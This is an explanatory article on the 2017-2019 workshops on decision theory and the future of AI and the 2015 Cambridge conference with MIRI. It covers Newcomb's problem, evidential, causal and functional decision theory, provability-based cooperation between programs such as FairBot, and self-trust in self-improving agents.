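# The Cambridge workshops on decision theory and the future of artificial intelligence

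## What were the workshops, and what divided the people invited to them?

"Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence" was a series of workshops, held from 2017 to 2019, at which philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists tried to work out what the theory of rational choice could contribute to the safe development of AI. The series' website, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, lists three meetings: at Trinity College, Cambridge, from 28 to 31 July 2017; at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy on 27 and 28 July 2018; and at the Australian National University in Canberra on 26 and 27 August 2019. Yang Liu and Huw Price of Cambridge and Stephan Hartmann of LMU Munich organised the first. COVID-19 prevented a fourth, planned for Peking University in August 2020. A special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese* came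 out in 2021.

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and wants. The usual answer is the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use in that sum, and had done so for decades when the workshops began. In May 2015 the dispute had already brought Price and his Cambridge colleague Arif Ahmed together with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, at a conference in Cambridge. The workshops continued the dispute, but neither Ahmed nor anyone on MIRI's staff appears in the programmes for 2017 and 2018.

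### The institutions

Price was involved in both of the Cambridge centres behind the series. According to his profile at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), he was its Academic Director from its launch in 2016 until October 2021, and he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. CSER studies dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple civilisation.

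DECISION-AI traces the workshops to a project at CSER funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The foundation also supported Liu's fellowship at CSER, as part of a programme called Managing Extreme Technological Risk, according to *Yang Liu*, a profile from CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre. CSER was worried about AI, among other technologies, and Liu's field was decision theory.

CFI had more money and a broader brief. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced a ten-year centre on the opportunities and challenges of AI, led by Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. "Decision Theory and AI" was one of its projects. Writing for the European Philosophy of Science Association, Price called such projects the "root structure" of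 a new community, meant to draw in researchers from many fields as well as produce results. In their *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) likewise wrote that the challenges of AI call for a new kind of interdisciplinary research community.

The Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP), at LMU Munich, applies logic and probability theory to philosophical questions, so it suited a subject between philosophy and computer science. Reuben Stern of LMU joined the three original organisers for the 2018 meeting, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Hartmann later continued the theme in a joint project with Cambridge from 2020 to 2024. One question in LMU Munich's *Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is how to make a machine's decisions understandable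 to a human.

MIRI's interest was much narrower. Its researchers in Berkeley wanted to know how to specify a machine smarter than people that would reliably pursue the goals its makers gave it, and they wanted to know this well before anyone could build one. They had concluded that this required a definition of a good decision, and that nobody had a satisfactory one. Newcomb's problem shows why they were dissatisfied with the existing definitions.

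### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. The predictor is gone by the time she chooses. Its forecasts are right 90% of the time, whichever way people choose, and the agent knows all of this.

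| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose she treats her own choice as a clue to what is in the box. If she takes one box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor saw it coming and filled the box. If she takes both, there is a 90% chance that it saw that coming too. Then:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

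Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Published versions usually make the predictor right 99% of the time, which gives an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the figures Price (2011) worked out in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. If the predictor is right with probability r, the expected value is $1,000,000 × r for one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r for both, so taking one box has the higher expected value whenever r is above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

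Now suppose she asks instead what her choice can bring about. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does at this point will move it. Let p be her probability that the box is full. Since her choice has no effect on the contents, the same p belongs in both sums:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whether p is 0.01 or 0.99. Both sums are arithmetically correct. The evidential sum uses a different probability of a full box for the one-boxer (0.9) than for the two-boxer (0.1), while the causal sum uses the same probability for both. The dispute is over which sum a rational agent should do. Price recalls that the philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, thought the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

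### What each theory holds fixed

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) put the two standard theories and MIRI's own alternative into a common notation, where a is an option, U is the utility of the outcome and E is an expected value. Under all three theories, the agent should imagine taking each option, work out the expected utility in the imagined situation, and take the option with the highest. The theories differ in how she should imagine taking an option.

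In evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act a that maximises E[U | a], her expected utility conditional on a. To evaluate an act, she adds "I do a" to her evidence and updates her other beliefs accordingly, holding fixed only what she has already observed. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the opaque box is evidence that it contains the larger prize, which counts in favour of doing so.

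Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act a that maximises expected utility, E[U | do(a)]. The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws causal relations as arrows between variables. To compute do(a), one sets the act to a, removes the arrows leading into it, and recalculates only the variables it affects. In Newcomb's problem, the act does not cause the forecast or the contents of the box, so both stay fixed.

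Functional decision theory (FDT) performs Pearl's surgery at a different place. It maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G) = a)], where P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) for the output of the decision procedure she is running. She supposes that this procedure, on these inputs, returns "one box", rather than that her hand reaches for one box. Everything that depends on the output then changes with it: her own act, the act of any copy of her running the same procedure, and the forecast of anyone who has modelled the procedure accurately. Everything else stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator causes the other to display 7336, but it would be odd to imagine one giving a different sum while the other still displayed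 7336.

If an act is correlated only with things it causes, the three formulas give the same number. FDT agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem, where both give $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking two, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes people to love smoking, and 99% of the people who have it also get a fatal cancer, against 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On textbook EDT she abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while on CDT and FDT she smokes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem contains a model of the agent's reasoning but the lesion does not, so on FDT her risk of cancer is the same whichever output she imagines her reasoning producing.

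FDT gives a different answer from both CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift into the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying would neither bring about anything she wants nor give her good news, so an agent who follows CDT or EDT keeps her money. An agent who foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her in the desert. An FDT agent pays because she treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the driver was already reading in the desert, and she still takes that dependence into account after she arrives.

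But using FDT means imagining something logically impossible, because a fixed function has only one output for a given input. The graph G has to encode what would follow if that output were different. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for drawing such a graph, and they thought this was perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They thought CDT had no equivalent gap, because Pearl had explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. The name "functional decision theory" dates from after the 2015 conference. In 2014, MIRI's researchers were still discussing predecessors such as Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory.

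### Where Price, Ahmed, Joyce and MIRI stood before 2015

Price had opposed CDT in print since *Against causal decision theory* (1986). Philosophers who gave up on EDT usually did so because of medical cases like the smoking lesion, and Price thought they had given up too soon. *Egan and Agents* discusses at length his own example of Coco, a chocolate lover prone to migraine. A pre-migraine state causes both Coco's craving for chocolate and the later headache; eating the chocolate does not cause the headache. Suppose that the state is 90% likely if Coco eats and 20% likely if he abstains, that it always leads to migraine, and that a migraine is worth −100 and the chocolate +1. Textbook EDT scores eating at −89 and abstaining at −20, so Coco abstains, even though this does nothing to prevent a migraine.

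Price replied that this sum leaves out some of Coco's evidence, because Coco knows why he would be abstaining. Most people who pass up chocolate do so because they have no craving, and for them abstaining is a sign that no migraine is on the way. Coco would be abstaining to avoid bad news, and he has no idea how common the pre-migraine state is among people who abstain for that reason. Without that figure, he should ignore the correlation and go by what he does know, which is that he enjoys chocolate. So EDT gives the sensible answer without any mention of causes.

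The reply may apply to more cases than it should. Andy Egan, another philosopher, had described a man called Paul who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like a world without psychopaths and is fairly sure that he isn't one, but he also believes that only a psychopath would press. Under CDT he should press, because pressing cannot make him a psychopath, and most people find that conclusion crazy. Under EDT he should not press. But if Coco may ignore what his choice reveals about him, Paul apparently may too, and Price's version of EDT then loses one of the best cases against CDT. *Egan and Agents* addresses this problem by arguing that Paul knows he will survive if he does not press, whatever his motives are, so he can still rely on that part of the evidence.

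By 2011 Price was trying to reconcile causal and evidential decision theory. He proposed that causal dependence just is evidential dependence as it appears to an agent who is deciding. The two theories then agree, and both recommend taking one box in the strongest versions of Newcomb's problem. To test which correlations should affect a decision, he imagined a random device making the choice. If the predictor can foresee even the device's choice, people assigned to one box still end up rich, so the correlation deserves to be taken seriously. But people assigned not to smoke will have the cancer gene as often as anyone else, so a smoker may ignore the correlation between smoking and the gene. Price expected causalists to object that this only changes the meaning of "cause". He challenged them to explain why causation in their sense should guide action at all in the odd cases where following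 it leaves people poorer.

Ahmed was less conciliatory. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) he defended the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of EDT outright and attacked CDT with cases of his own. Weirich's (2015) review of the book describes several of them. One, Betting on the Past, relies on determinism rather than a predictor. Alice believes that her choices are free and yet fully determined by the past. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second of two bets. The first bet wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends the first bet because it is $9 better whatever the past was like. But if Alice takes the first bet then P is false, so she is bound to lose $1, and if she takes the second then P is true, so she is bound to win $1.

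Another of Ahmed's cases applies the causalists' favourite complaint about one-boxers, that they could have done better, to causalists themselves. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75; a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting on "right" yields $25 in total, while taking only the opaque box and betting on "wrong" yields $75. A follower of CDT may well do the former, and so could have done better by the causalists' own standard. Weirich objected that an agent directly controls each choice as it comes but controls the sequence only indirectly, so a causalist can apply the standard to single choices and refuse to apply it to sequences. That seems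 a fair reply, although it leaves the causalist defending a pair of choices that is certain to yield $50 less.

The best-known defender of CDT in this group was James Joyce of the University of Michigan, who had published a book on its foundations in 1999. In a talk at Groningen, Joyce (2009) summarised CDT as the theory that an agent should choose the act A that maximises the sum, over all K, of P(K) × u(A, K). Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. Newcomb's problem has in effect two such hypotheses, one with a full box and one with an empty box. The formula uses P(K) rather than the probability of K given the act, which is why the same p appeared in both rows of the causal sum above. This means that what an act reveals affects the choice only if it is evidence about what the act will cause.

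Joyce answered the taunt that one-boxers are rich and two-boxers are not by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent is not to blame for facing a situation rigged against her. Weirich notes that causalists generally accept that someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem would be rational to make herself a one-boxer before the prediction, if she can. They deny that this makes it rational to take one box after the prediction has been made. Egan's button case troubled them more. Weirich credits Joyce with distinguishing principles for evaluating options from principles for choosing among them, which lets a causalist rate pressing the button above not pressing it and still advise Paul not to press it.

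MIRI came to the subject with a different question. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to specify a procedure that always finds the best action available to an agent. The obvious procedure is to work out what would happen if the agent took each available action, then pick the best. Since a deterministic program will take only one of those actions, this requires working out what would happen in situations that the program's own code rules out. Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory account of how to do this.

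Soares and Fallenstein used the example of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The copies cannot influence each other, but they are certain to make the same move. A program that reasons causally treats the other copy's move as fixed, so it betrays, and both copies end up worse off than if neither had. Soares and Fallenstein also saw that "do what your copy does" doesn't solve the problem until someone defines a copy. They asked about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, and about one that makes the same move only 98% of the time. They worried because causal reasoning seemed powerful enough to run a very intelligent system, which could then act badly in a systematic way even if its goals were sound.

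By this date MIRI's researchers had rejected both standard theories. In the research agenda Soares and Fallenstein argued only against causal reasoning, but their technical report of the same year, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describes the shortcomings of both EDT and CDT. MIRI had not solved the problem in 2014, but it had some leads. Dai's theory did better than CDT in the cases its researchers cared about, and Bárász and colleagues had written programs that read each other's source code and cooperate when they can prove that the other will, without becoming exploitable.

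Price and Ahmed, like MIRI, would take one box from a good enough predictor, but Price agreed with MIRI less than this suggests. He recommended one box in what he called the most "supernatural" versions of the puzzle, but expected to side with the causalists in realistic ones, because a realistic predictor could not foresee the outcome of a random device. Soares thought the realistic versions were the important ones. In *An introduction to Newcomblike problems*, a post on his blog Minding Our Way, he called a situation Newcomblike if another agent knows something about one's decision algorithm, however imperfectly, and he promised to argue that such situations are the norm. For MIRI, Price's test seems to give the wrong answer even for two identical programs. If a coin picks one program's move, the other program's move no longer tracks it, so by Price's standard the correlation between the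 programs should carry no more weight than the one between smoking and the gene.

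## What did MIRI and the Cambridge philosophers discuss in 2015?

MIRI's researchers and the philosophers met at Newnham College, Cambridge, from 13 to 19 May 2015 for a conference called "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". MIRI had announced it in July 2014, with Ahmed and Price as lead organisers and MIRI, CSER and the university's philosophers as joint hosts. MIRI also paid for it. Two philosophical bodies, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, added money for graduate bursaries, as Ahmed explained in his mailing-list notice *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*.

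MIRI and the Cambridge philosophers discussed agents that can predict their own decisions while still making them. In Egan's example, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The more confident he becomes that he will press it, the more reason he has to think he is a psychopath, and the worse pressing looks, so his prediction of his choice affects the choice itself. For MIRI, the extreme case was a program that can read its own source code.

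### The programme

The final list had twenty speakers. Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and Nate Soares were on MIRI's staff, and Soares was about to become its executive director. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford was a MIRI research associate. Vladimir Slepnev, who worked at Google, had attended a MIRI workshop. The provisional schedule in the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference* has none of the five speaking in the first three days.

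Those days went mostly to philosophers. Ahmed gave a tutorial for newcomers, and Price spoke on "What Ramsey got right". Wlodek Rabinowicz discussed planning and self-prediction in sequences of choices, Jenann Ismael the paradox of predictability, and Preston Greene "Causal Unratifiability and the Simulation Argument". Kenny Easwaran's attempt to classify Newcomb-style problems later became Easwaran's *A classification of Newcomb problems and decision theories*. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern talked about "Language-based games", and on the Friday evening Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave a public lecture on the long-term future of AI. The two groups then alternated:

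| Day | MIRI-related talks | Other talks |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 16 May | Fallenstein, "Vingean Reflection"; Soares, "What is a what if?"; Armstrong, "Anthropic decision theory" | Reuben Stern, "Interventionist decision theory" |
| Monday 18 May | LaVictoire, "Decision theory and the logic of provability" | Catrin Campbell-Moore, "Rational requirements and self-reference"; Joyce, "The epistemology of choice"; Alan Hájek, "Deliberation welcomes prediction" |
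| Tuesday 19 May | Slepnev, "Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals" | Russell, "Deliberating about deliberating" |

Most talks had two-hour slots, which left time for discussion, but nobody who was there seems to have published an account of what was said. MIRI afterwards listed the talks that bore on its research agenda and thanked its co-organisers. In a comment under *Vladimir Slepnev talks about logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev mentioned only that a later talk in Tel Aviv was much the same as the Cambridge one. Slepnev's slides survive, and the other MIRI speakers wrote papers on the subjects of their talks. The slides and papers make the speakers' positions fairly clear, but how Joyce or Hájek replied is unknown.

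### What would happen if a program chose otherwise?

Soares spoke about a problem from MIRI's research agenda, which was how to reason about what would happen if a deterministic program did something its own code rules out. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) called such suppositions "counterpossibles" because they are logically impossible.

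Causal decision theory uses Pearl's surgery on the causal graph, and Soares and Fallenstein had two objections to this. One was that nobody had explained how to find the agent's action in the graph. A sufficiently accurate description of a computer describes its transistors, and if the agent runs on several machines at once, it is hard to say which part of the graph is the action.

Their other complaint, repeated from the research agenda but now with numbers, was that CDT makes a program defect against, or betray, its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. If both copies cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. CDT treats the probability p that the other copy cooperates as fixed, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have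 had 2.

The first of the two attempts in the paper's title was an early form of the graph that MIRI later used for functional decision theory, in which both copies' moves depend on the output of one algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein could specify the graph in simple cases. For example, if an opponent makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. But they had no rule for deriving such a graph from a description of the world, or for how a change in one algorithm's output should affect another algorithm that merely correlates with it, such as an opponent working from an imperfect model of the agent.

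The second attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code statements about programs as statements about numbers, so the agent can use PA to prove things about what programs do. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries each action in turn, looking for a proof in PA that if it takes this action, this outcome follows. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. Against its copy, it first looks for a way to get 3. It finds no proof that cooperating yields 3, and none that defecting does, because the copy would defect too. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields it, and cooperates.

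But some of these proofs are worthless, because in logic an "if … then" statement with a false first half counts as true whatever its second half is. Soares and Fallenstein imagined using the procedure to evaluate a program that always outputs Low, where the outputs High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA can prove that this program does not output Med, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3. A search that tries Med before High will then select Med as the program's best action.

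The flaw is less damaging when the agent evaluates itself. Suppose PA could prove that the agent will not take some action. PA could then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search would stop at that outcome. Since PA has proved that the agent won't take this action, the agent would have to take another one that provably leads to the best outcome, and it would get that outcome. So PA can prove that the agent will not take some action only if the agent is going to get the best outcome anyway. Soares and Fallenstein still thought the procedure inadequate, because it cannot weigh probabilities and requires an oracle that can determine whether a proof exists. They were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

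Slepnev applied the same idea to Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. In Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, the agent and its surroundings are sentences of arithmetic that refer to one another. A is true if the agent takes one box, P if the predictor forecast that it would, B1 if the agent gets the $1,000, and B2 if it gets the million. With ↔ for "if and only if" and ¬ for "not", the problem becomes:

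P ↔ A, B1 ↔ ¬A, B2 ↔ P

The agent first checks whether taking one box provably yields both prizes, and then whether taking two does. Neither does, because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 and a two-boxer doesn't get the million. The agent then checks whether taking one box provably yields the million alone. This follows directly from the three equations, so the agent takes one box.

A causalist would presumably object that, although P ↔ A is true, the forecast existed before the choice, so the agent is not entitled to suppose that P would have been different if A had been. Slepnev's agent cannot take this objection into account, because sentences of arithmetic have no order in time. Whether that is a defect in the model or its whole merit is part of the old dispute between causalists and their opponents.

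Slepnev also discussed a case where the agent has lost track of where it is. To get home, a driver must go straight on at the first of two identical intersections and turn off at the second, but cannot remember which one this is. Always going straight on or always turning off fails. If the driver tosses a coin at each intersection, going straight on for heads and turning off for tails, one trip in four ends at home. Armstrong's talk covered this kind of uncertainty in general. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) proposed finding the right decision directly, without first calculating the probability of being in each position.

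### Two programs that cooperate by proof

LaVictoire discussed a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Since the 1980s, game theorists had known of a program that does well in this game by cooperating only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it. But if a programmer adds a comment to one of two such programs, without changing anything it does, they defect against each other.

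Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including LaVictoire and Fallenstein, described a less brittle program called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). FairBot looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both should fail to find one and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016), who worked at MIRI, described seeing dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to work out the outcome without hints. All of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

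The two programs cooperate, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ in PA". Löb's theorem is that if PA can prove □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then PA can prove φ itself. Let X be the statement that program 1 cooperates with program 2, and Y the statement that program 2 cooperates with program 1.

1. Program 2 cooperates if there is a proof of X, and program 1 cooperates if there is a proof of Y. This is plain from their code, so PA can prove □X → Y and □Y → X.
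2. So PA can prove that if X and Y are both provable, then X and Y are both true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "X and Y" can extract a proof of each half. PA can prove this too.
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA can prove that if "X and Y" is provable, then "X and Y" is true.
5. Step 4 has the form □φ → φ, with "X and Y" as φ. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "X and Y".

So the proofs that the two programs are looking for exist. Each finds its proof and cooperates, and each gets 2.

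The surprising step relies on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that ψ is provable. Then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA also proves that ψ is provable, so it proves φ. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ. The theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ, so PA also proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ and therefore, by the first argument, φ.

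The same five steps also lead two programs to defect if each is written to defect whenever it can prove that the other defects, and to cooperate otherwise. FairBots cooperate because they search for a proof of cooperation instead.

Slepnev was the first to prove the FairBot result, in an unpublished draft. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it holds even for programs written in different languages. FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. For the second proof it needs a slightly stronger system than PA, with the extra axiom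 that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists.

All these agents had unlimited time to search for proofs, which no real program has. Critch addressed this in 2016 by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that check every proof up to k characters long still cooperate if k is large enough. Critch also related this to causal decision theory. A FairBot benefits from cooperating because its opponent reads its code before it gives its answer. The predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise acts before the agent chooses.

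### Trusting a successor

The same theorem that allows FairBots to cooperate makes it hard for a program to trust itself. Fallenstein's talk was about an AI system that designs its own replacement. If the system could predict in detail what a more intelligent successor would do, it would already be as intelligent as the successor, so it has to judge the successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares called this "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

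*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) had examined the difficulty in a simple model. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default, and the agent accepts a suggestion if its proof is valid. Suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design. The successor will depart from its own default only when it has proved that doing so is no worse, so the agent would like to conclude that the successor will always do at least as well as the default. But this assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent must prove □φ → φ in its own system, and by Löb's theorem it can do so only where it can already prove φ. If the system included □φ → φ as an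 axiom for every φ, it could prove that 0 = 1. So the agent cannot approve even an obviously harmless rewrite of its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had named this the Löbian obstacle.

An agent that trusts its successors too readily has a different problem. Suppose it wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, it will be in the same position a moment later, and will then either press it or have good reason to think someone eventually will. It concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so no one ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. They pointed out that an agent limited by the Löbian obstacle does press the button, because it cannot justify waiting.

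One way around the problem is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms than its predecessor. An agent with a system seven steps above the ordinary axioms of set theory can prove that the system six steps above them is trustworthy, and so on down, but the sequence ends after seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares were more hopeful about an endless series of systems in which each one can prove the next trustworthy for a restricted class of statements, including ones like "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world".

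Self-trust also causes trouble with memory. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post written after a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can infer that it once had a proof, but not that the theorem is true. MIRI's researchers used formal proofs because they had no better model of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent, but they did not expect real AI systems to rely entirely on proofs. By 2019, according to *Embedded Agency*, the results still covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good-enough outcome. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that if proposed successors can refer to the test they must pass, no test that always finishes can accept every good successor and reject every bad one.

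### Where the questions met

Philosophers already knew Soares's question in another form. If the laws of nature are deterministic and someone had chosen differently, either the laws would have failed or the distant past would have been different. McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that this is easily turned into counterexamples to CDT, and Ahmed's Betting on the Past is one. But Ahmed's Alice only has to imagine a different history, which is at least logically possible, while Soares's program has to evaluate what would happen if a fixed calculation gave a different result. Philosophers' usual appeal to possible worlds is little help with that.

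Both groups also had trouble with an agent that knows too much about its own choice. Hájek's talk attacked the thesis, which Price accepts, that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their options while deliberating. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, where he thanks the conference audience, Hájek sets out the philosophers' standard tools, including the usual formula for the probability of A given B, which divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B. If an agent is certain that she will not do B, the formula divides by zero and cannot tell her what doing B would lead to. If a proof-searching agent can prove that it will not do B, it can prove any statement of the form "if I do B, then A", whether or not A would really follow. Giving B a probability of 0.3 avoids the philosophers' problem, but Peano arithmetic (PA) has no counterpart to that probability, since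 it either proves a statement or does not.

Fallenstein's problem is also related to Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which Hájek appeals to in his paper. Under this principle, one's credence in a claim today should equal the credence one expects to have in it later. This rule for trusting one's future self raises no Löbian obstacle, because the usual theory of credence assumes that an agent already knows every logical truth. *Embedded Agency* explains that such an agent can trust its future self to act rationally only by knowing in advance which policy that self will follow. The Vingean principle rules this out when the future self is smarter.

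Neither side had a theory of uncertainty about logic, which would have given them something closer to a common language. Such a theory would let an agent assign a probability of, say, 0.3 to a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or refuted. Soares and Fallenstein thought this might help with counterpossibles, and Slepnev asked on the closing slide how to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts.

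They also wanted different things from a theory. Slepnev asked what the correct decision is, "never mind the reasoning cost", and was not interested in modelling human decisions or building efficient algorithms. Julia Haas had spoken on the first day about "non-ideal agents", and the title of Russell's talk, given the same morning as Slepnev's, suggests that it was about the cost of reasoning.

Price came away interested enough to announce a graduate seminar in Cambridge that October with Yang Liu, who had just arrived at CSER from Columbia. They hoped to cover enough decision theory for students to see why it seemed to matter for "friendly AI".

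## Can an agent assign a probability to its own choice while it is choosing?

At Newnham, Hájek attacked the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction" (DCOP). Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. A waiter who knows her habits may think it 70% likely that she will order red. According to DCOP, the diner herself cannot rationally assign any probability to either choice while she is still deciding. She can still predict what she will drink next week, or what the man at the next table will drink tonight.

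This matters for Newcomb's problem because an agent's credence about her own choice fixes her credence about the box. Let x be her credence that she will take one box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, her credence that the opaque box is full should be 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. If she has no credence about her choice, she has none about the box either. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't require a credence about the box here, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever that credence is. In some other cases, CDT does require such a credence.

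### Betting on one's own act

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. His main reason was that they are of no use in making a decision. A diner choosing a wine compares how much she would enjoy each one, and doesn't consider how likely she is to order it. Isaac Levi of Columbia University gave the thesis its slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he held that an agent who is choosing must regard every option as a serious possibility and should assign no probability to any of them.

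Both relied on an argument about bets. Someone who is 70% confident of rain should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, or up to $7 for one that pays $10. It is the ratio of price to prize that reveals the credence. Now suppose that the diner values red wine at $14 and white at $10, and someone offers her bets on her ordering white:

| Price of bet | Prize if she orders white | Price ÷ prize | Profit | White wine plus profit | Does she accept? |
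|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | 0.25 | $3 | $13 | No |
| $1 | $6 | 0.17 | $5 | $15 | Yes |
| $95 | $100 | 0.95 | $5 | $15 | Yes |

She accepts the bet whenever the profit is more than $4, because it then pays her to order white and collect. Her choices are reasonable, but they reflect her preferences rather than how confident she is that she will order white, because the bet itself gives her a new reason to order it. If the ratio revealed a credence, refusing the bet in the top row would mean that she is at most 25% confident of ordering white, and accepting the one in the bottom row would mean that she is at least 95% confident.

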